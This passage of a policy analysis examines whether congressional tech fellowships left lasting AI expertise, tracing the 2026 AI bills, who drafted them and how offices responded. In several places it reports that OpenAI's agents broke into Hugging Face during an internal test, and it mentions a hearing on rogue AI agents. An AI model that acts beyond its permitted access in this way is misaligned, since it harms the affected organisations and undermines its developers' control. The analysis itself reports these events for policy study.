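Trade groups brief the same staff. In May 2026 the ITI Institute, a nonprofit tied to a technology trade association, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days of tours, dinners and briefings with companies including Google, Nvidia and Dell. The group included senior lawyers from the House subcommittee that oversees AI and the legislative directors of two co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force, according to *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026).

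Four days after the aides returned, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft AI bill. It would require audits of large developers and bar states from passing new AI rules for three years, a kind of limit the trade association had sought. A text that long was probably almost finished before the trip, so the timing is weak evidence that the trip changed it. The trip is better evidence that companies had regular access to the staff who would handle the bill next.

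Trahan also hosts a TechCongress fellow, who works on consumer protection and privacy. A simple count would count the draft toward the total for offices with fellows, although no public evidence links the fellow to it.

Outside contact may affect what senior aides think. In 2016, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed 101 senior aides from 91 offices for *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2018). The aides often misjudged what their constituents wanted on five issues, including gun control and the minimum wage. Aides with more contact with business and conservative groups were less accurate.

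The researchers also used a list experiment, a way of asking about behavior that people may not want to admit. Some respondents see a list of harmless statements, while others see the same list with a sensitive one added. Each person reports only how many are true, and the difference between the groups' averages gives the share for whom the sensitive one is true. About 45 percent of the aides had changed their opinion of a bill after a group gave their boss a campaign contribution, though this figure is imprecise because only 101 respondents were split into groups. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues did not measure whether the changed opinions affected any policy.

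Such briefings hide a fellow's effect if they reach host and comparison offices equally. They exaggerate it if companies concentrate on offices that lead on AI, since those are most likely to have fellows. Aides have to disclose privately funded trips, so a researcher can at least check whether aides in host offices took more.

### Influence that leaves no bill

A fellow may be most useful when an office decides not to do something. If a fellow explains that a licensing threshold would cover university researchers and the senator drops the bill, the office has one fewer bill than a matched office without a fellow. The fellow's influence would then count as a failure in a comparison of the bills each office produced.

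Some of this influence leaves traces. The public record shows when a member withdraws support from a bill, and a reintroduced bill may lack a provision from the earlier version. If the office abandoned an idea before introducing anything, interviews are probably the only source. Researchers should therefore describe bill counts as a measure of how much an office proposed, not how much a fellow mattered.

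### Signs that would still be informative

An office that kept up its AI work after the fellow left would be informative, because Kao and Ji's results suggest that an aide's contribution normally stops at departure. The strongest evidence would come from an office that had done nothing on AI before the fellow came and hosted no other fellow afterward. Heinrich's office was already interested in AI, and Rounds's office has a new fellow in 2026, so neither qualifies. The type of work also matters, because reintroducing an old bill takes little effort, while writing new provisions or questioning an agency about how it carried out an earlier law requires someone who still understands the subject.

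A fellow might instead continue the work in a new office. If a former fellow joined an office with no record on AI, and that office soon introduced a bill with the same unusual definition as a bill from the old office, the fellow would be the most likely link. However, the new office might have hired the fellow because it had already decided to write an AI bill.

Kao and Ji had the same difficulty, since they could not use an office's past output to detect a decision it made a month before hiring someone. As a check, they used moves that were partly predictable from events such as an election defeat, after which a member's staff often find jobs with others from the same state. The share of the gap in bills attributed to staff rose to 85.5 percent, but the estimate was too imprecise for them to rely on. For AI fellows, the equivalent would be a former fellow who had to take a job elsewhere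 because their boss lost a seat. Such cases will be rare, but each would be better evidence than several ordinary hires.

If AI work declined at the old office and grew at the new one when a fellow changed offices, the fellow clearly mattered, but the old office kept little of the fellow's influence. That influence would last only as long as the fellow stayed in Congress. The average House aide in Kao and Ji's data stayed just over two years.

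## What the return of attention in 2026 shows about staff expertise

Members' interest in frontier AI faded after the 2023 surge and returned in 2026. Too few offices have hosted fellows for a clean comparison, but the return allows a cruder test of Congress as a whole. If the fellows of 2022 and 2023 left expertise behind, congressional offices should have been better prepared the second time, and offices that had hosted or hired fellows should have been better prepared than the rest. The second difference would be stronger evidence of the fellows' influence, because Congress could have become better prepared for reasons unrelated to them.

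### From the June draft to the November elections

Interest returned before the summer's best-known incident. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, told Hendrix that Anthropic's Mythos model had demonstrated "in an instant" how much risk AI carries (*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). On June 4 she and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, provided for outside audits, and overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

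Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, before it knew who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its agents had done it. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced a bill on testing frontier models the same day (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On July 23, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026).

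According to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), he and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a revised version of part of their June draft, on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) dated the introduction to a Tuesday, which would make it July 21. The sponsors' date is more likely because the two bills' numbers, H.R. 9917 and H.R. 9925, are only eight apart.

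Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic around September 9, and 27 members of Congress reposted his warning, by The Stanford Review's count. A week later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the midterms had essentially gone, though a few senators were still trying. On November 3, Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a 56–44 Senate majority, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

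### Who wrote the bills

No public document identifies the aides who worked on the Kill Switch Act or the FRONTIER Act. The sponsors' press releases credit only members of Congress. Lawyers in the House's Office of the Legislative Counsel usually turn an office's instructions into legal text, so the person who wrote a clause often did not come up with the idea.

The clearest trace of a fellow is in Trahan's office, and it dates from before the 2023 surge. Anna Lenhart was Trahan's senior legislative aide and technology adviser, according to FOSI's *Anna Lenhart*. According to another biography with the same title, she worked there during the 2021–22 Congress, after a TechCongress fellowship on the House Judiciary Committee's investigation of digital markets. During that Congress, Trahan introduced a social media bill, the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act. Trahan told Hendrix that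 her AI draft also starts with transparency and audits, because other policies depend on being able to see what companies are doing.

Lenhart, a former fellow, therefore advised Trahan at about the time the congresswoman's office settled on the approach it used in 2026. Lenhart's knowledge may have stayed in the office after she left for a university post and then the White House science office, which Kao and Ji's study of House aides suggests is rare. But there is no public evidence that she designed the earlier bill, and her fellowship predated Horizon. Trahan's 2026 fellow works on privacy. The TechCongress fellow who covers AI regulation in the House serves with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, who did not help introduce either bill.

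Lieu's office had a senior policy adviser in 2025, according to a travel filing published by the Clerk of the House. The trip's organizers had invited staff of members interested in innovation. The filing does not show whether the adviser had been a fellow.

The members themselves may explain more. Obernolte has a master's degree in artificial intelligence and Lieu a bachelor's in computer science, and they led the House's 24-member AI task force in the previous Congress. In April 2026 they introduced a bill that combined more than 20 proposals, many of them based on the task force's report, according to *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). This is good evidence that work continued while attention was low, and that it continued because of two members who kept their seats.

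House members sponsored most of the 2026 bills, but the hosts Politico named in 2023 included no House member's personal office. Warner was not among the Senate hosts it named. Horizon has since placed fellows in more offices, possibly including a 2026 sponsor's. The best example from a known 2023 host is still the testing bill that Senator Blumenthal introduced with Senator Hawley in September 2025, before attention returned.

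### Signs that offices were prepared

The speed of the June draft suggests that its sponsors already had material to work from. *The Democrat who thinks she can land an AI deal with Republicans* (2026), published on May 26, reported that Trahan had become serious about a bipartisan deal only in the previous three weeks. She and Obernolte released the 269-page draft nine days later. Representative Scott Franklin of Florida, who supports the draft, said it built on the task force's work. Lawyers at DLA Piper, whom Hendrix cites, thought its rules for frontier developers drew on laws in California, New York and Illinois.

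In 2023 Congress had no such stock of text. Blumenthal and Hawley took until September, ten months after ChatGPT's release, to publish a short outline. But some of the improvement by 2026 came from state legislatures, which had since written laws that Congress could copy.

The sponsors also used the seven weeks between the June draft and the FRONTIER Act to narrow the override of state laws and tighten the rules on audits and incident reports. Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy wrote that the act "wasn't a panic bill scribbled over a weekend." His remark appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise that Rep. Lori Trahan's staff selected. But ARI, which had campaigned against the June draft, also conceded in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the sponsors had dealt with some of its most serious objections.

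A Senate Homeland Security hearing on rogue AI agents that autumn offers another sign of staff expertise. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes an observer who found that every senator knew details of the Hugging Face break-in and that most understood terms such as "misalignment," which describes an AI system pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Aides usually prepare senators' questions, so good questions are partly evidence about staff. The Homeland Security Committee hosted a TechCongress fellow in 2023 and another in 2025, and hired one that year, so if fellowships leave expertise behind, the committee should have been ready.

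The link is still weak. There is no public evidence that the former fellow worked on the hearing, and the staff had weeks to prepare for it. The observer who came away "incredibly encouraged" was comparing the senators with his own low expectations, not with a 2023 hearing.

### Signs that they were not

After the June draft, Samuel Hammond described aides who come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI. He told Transformer that technical talent is scarce in Congress generally, "but especially on the right." Hammond's think tank trains conservative staff, so he has an interest in describing a shortage, and the aides who seek him out are probably those who most need help. Even so, his account suggests that some offices were starting with almost no AI expertise in mid-2026.

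Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. He told Intelligencer, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, that he had arranged to see one representative in September, but about six members of Congress came through the room "frantically asking a bunch of questions," such as how much time was left and what to do. He thought it was the first time they had asked. Mowshowitz also writes that Representative Greg Casar of Texas became convinced of the danger by reading the book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, which suggests that it wasn't an aide who convinced him.

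These meetings are weaker evidence of ignorance than they seem. Members who already had good advice had less reason to join, and even an expert aide could not say how much time was left. Members may also ask an advocate "What do we do?" to hear what he wants. Soares does not name the members in his account, so a researcher cannot use it to check whether any of them had employed a fellow.

The Kill Switch Act contains a more concrete sign of poor preparation. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents outside "structured testing" and only systems offered to other parties. Lieu cited the Hugging Face break-in when he introduced the bill, but the bill might not have applied to it, because the break-in began during an internal OpenAI test with a model the company had not released.

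An aide who knew how companies test models would probably have noticed the gap, given time. The gap suggests, though, that Lieu's office had written most of the text before July 21, since an office responding to the break-in would hardly have written a bill that excluded it. Lieu had a bill ready, but it had not had a careful technical review against the break-in.

### Other explanations for the response

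Several other causes could have produced the same bills without help from former fellows. We would expect different dates, sponsors and wording depending on the cause.

If the break-in itself drove the response, bills should have appeared only after it, from members with no earlier record on AI, whereas if staff expertise mattered, some of the work should have come before it. The break-in does explain why July was so busy. Representative Erin Houchin of Indiana, a FRONTIER Act sponsor, cited it as something that had happened "just this week." But it does not explain the contents of the bills, because the June draft came first and the kill switch idea was older still. California's legislature had included a kill switch in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, according to the privacy association IAPP. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers group with roots in effective altruism, argues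 that the Hugging Face hacks and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. That is an advocate's judgment, but it is plausible as an explanation of support for the bills, which is a separate question from who wrote them.

Public opinion should move members of Congress when voters start to care, and toward whatever voters want, regardless of how much their aides know. Early in 2026, an Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites found that 65 percent of Americans already thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Later, the pollster David Shor, whom thezvi quotes, found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week, around the time of Coxon's resignation, as in the whole previous year, though AI still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. The one-week rise came about seven weeks after the July bills, so it cannot have caused them.

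Public opinion seems to explain the changes in autumn 2026 better than staff expertise does. By November Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal standard. All three main frontier AI bills in early December left stronger state laws in place (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Aides did not need to learn anything new about AI to make that change, but the members of Congress they worked for had just seen an election. In an exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined AI with data centers, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers, so many may have been thinking about electricity bills.

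Advertising seems to explain members' positions better than campaign donations do. Donors linked to Anthropic gave to both Lieu and Obernolte, yet Lieu and his co-chairs on the House Democrats' AI commission said that Obernolte's June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht describes an ARI campaign against Trahan that attacked the draft's override of state laws and ignored its safety rules. Tech Oversight Project's *TOP-PPP POLL* (2026) had already publicized a survey in which most of her constituents opposed her plans. Trahan later narrowed the override clause, but she might have done so without the ads, because unions and civil rights advocates also objected to it and she had asked for criticism.

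If advocacy groups supplied the text, their unusual wording should appear in the bills, and offices without specialists should produce bills as detailed as those from other offices. Trahan said her June draft relied on "independent verification organizations," private bodies that would work inside AI companies and check their safety measures. California's SB 813 uses the same term. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that favors such private verifiers, praised the FRONTIER Act for including them, while two other groups said the sponsors had taken in a lot of outside feedback. MacKenzie's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* shows that ARI was ready to endorse the Kill Switch Act before its sponsors had formally introduced it.

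Someone in each office still had to decide which suggestions to accept. Trahan and Obernolte kept a provision that would end the force of state laws at once, although the private auditing market would take years to develop. ARI considered this a serious mistake. An aide who understood audits could have defended the provision or warned against it. The outside groups dealt directly with the sponsors' staff, so they could tell a researcher which aides made the technical decisions and whether any had been fellows.

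If warnings from people inside AI companies brought attention back, new proposals should address what those people feared. The open letter that employees signed in July and Coxon's resignation in September both warned about AI that automates its own development. Hashim and colleagues call the SAFE AI Act, which three House members released as a draft in early December, the first bill to address that problem directly. It would let the government's testing center limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of their development. The order of events fits this explanation well. Staff knowledge could explain how members turned a warning into workable legal limits, but not why they took up the subject when they did.

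### The Congress that begins in January 2027

Lieu wants the House to pass the Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, when any bill that has not passed expires. If it fails and he reintroduces it, the new text will show whether his office has closed the gap for internal testing. Closing it would be only modest evidence of expertise, since Broadband Breakfast has already described the problem publicly.

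The turnover will be a harder test. Republicans won 220 House seats in 2024 and can hold at most 176 in the new House, so at least 44 Republican members' offices will close without a Republican successor. Those offices can have up to eighteen permanent staff each, or nearly 800 in total, not counting offices affected by retirements in safe seats. Committee staffs will change too, because the majority party customarily controls about two-thirds of their budgets. Most of the aides who must look for work will be Republicans, and Hammond says technical talent is scarcest on that side. They may include former Horizon fellows, since most of Horizon's congressional placements had been with Republican offices.

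In 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis hired a former TechCongress fellow to advise on AI and export controls. Lummis chose not to run again, so the job will end with her term. Her staff will then disperse, and anything the adviser taught them will reach another office only if they or the adviser go to work there.

Payroll records for early 2027 will show which former fellows found new jobs in Congress. The best comparison is with aides from the same closing offices who were never fellows. If fellowships gave people skills that offices value, former fellows should find new congressional jobs more often than those aides and continue their AI work there. But if the 35 fellows that TechCongress counts as having become staff were spread evenly across House offices, only three or four would be in offices that Republicans lost, so a researcher would have to follow each one individually.

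High demand for AI staff will make it harder to tell whether the fellowships had a lasting effect. If Democrats hire every aide who knows the subject, a former fellow's new job will reflect the shortage of such people and won't show that the fellowship made a difference. The clearest evidence will come from former fellows hired by freshmen who did not campaign on AI, because an AI bill from one of those offices is less likely to reflect plans the member already had.

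New institutions may also need specialists. As of October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a select panel on AI, though some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one, according to Lau and colleagues. Such a panel could hire its own experts. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which more than two dozen House members joined in November, probably cannot, because the House no longer lets such groups have their own staff. The caucus plans to rely on its members' contacts in industry, government and intelligence when an AI system fails, so its founders evidently still expect to seek technical help outside Congress.

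The number of new laws would be a poor measure of staff expertise in this Congress. Wiblin expects President Trump to veto strong AI rules, and overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. He also expects a more serious incident to draw in lawmakers who had ignored AI, and the typical lawmaker working on it to know less than today's do as a result. The newcomers' first drafts and hearing questions would show whether knowledge had reached offices that never sought a fellow.
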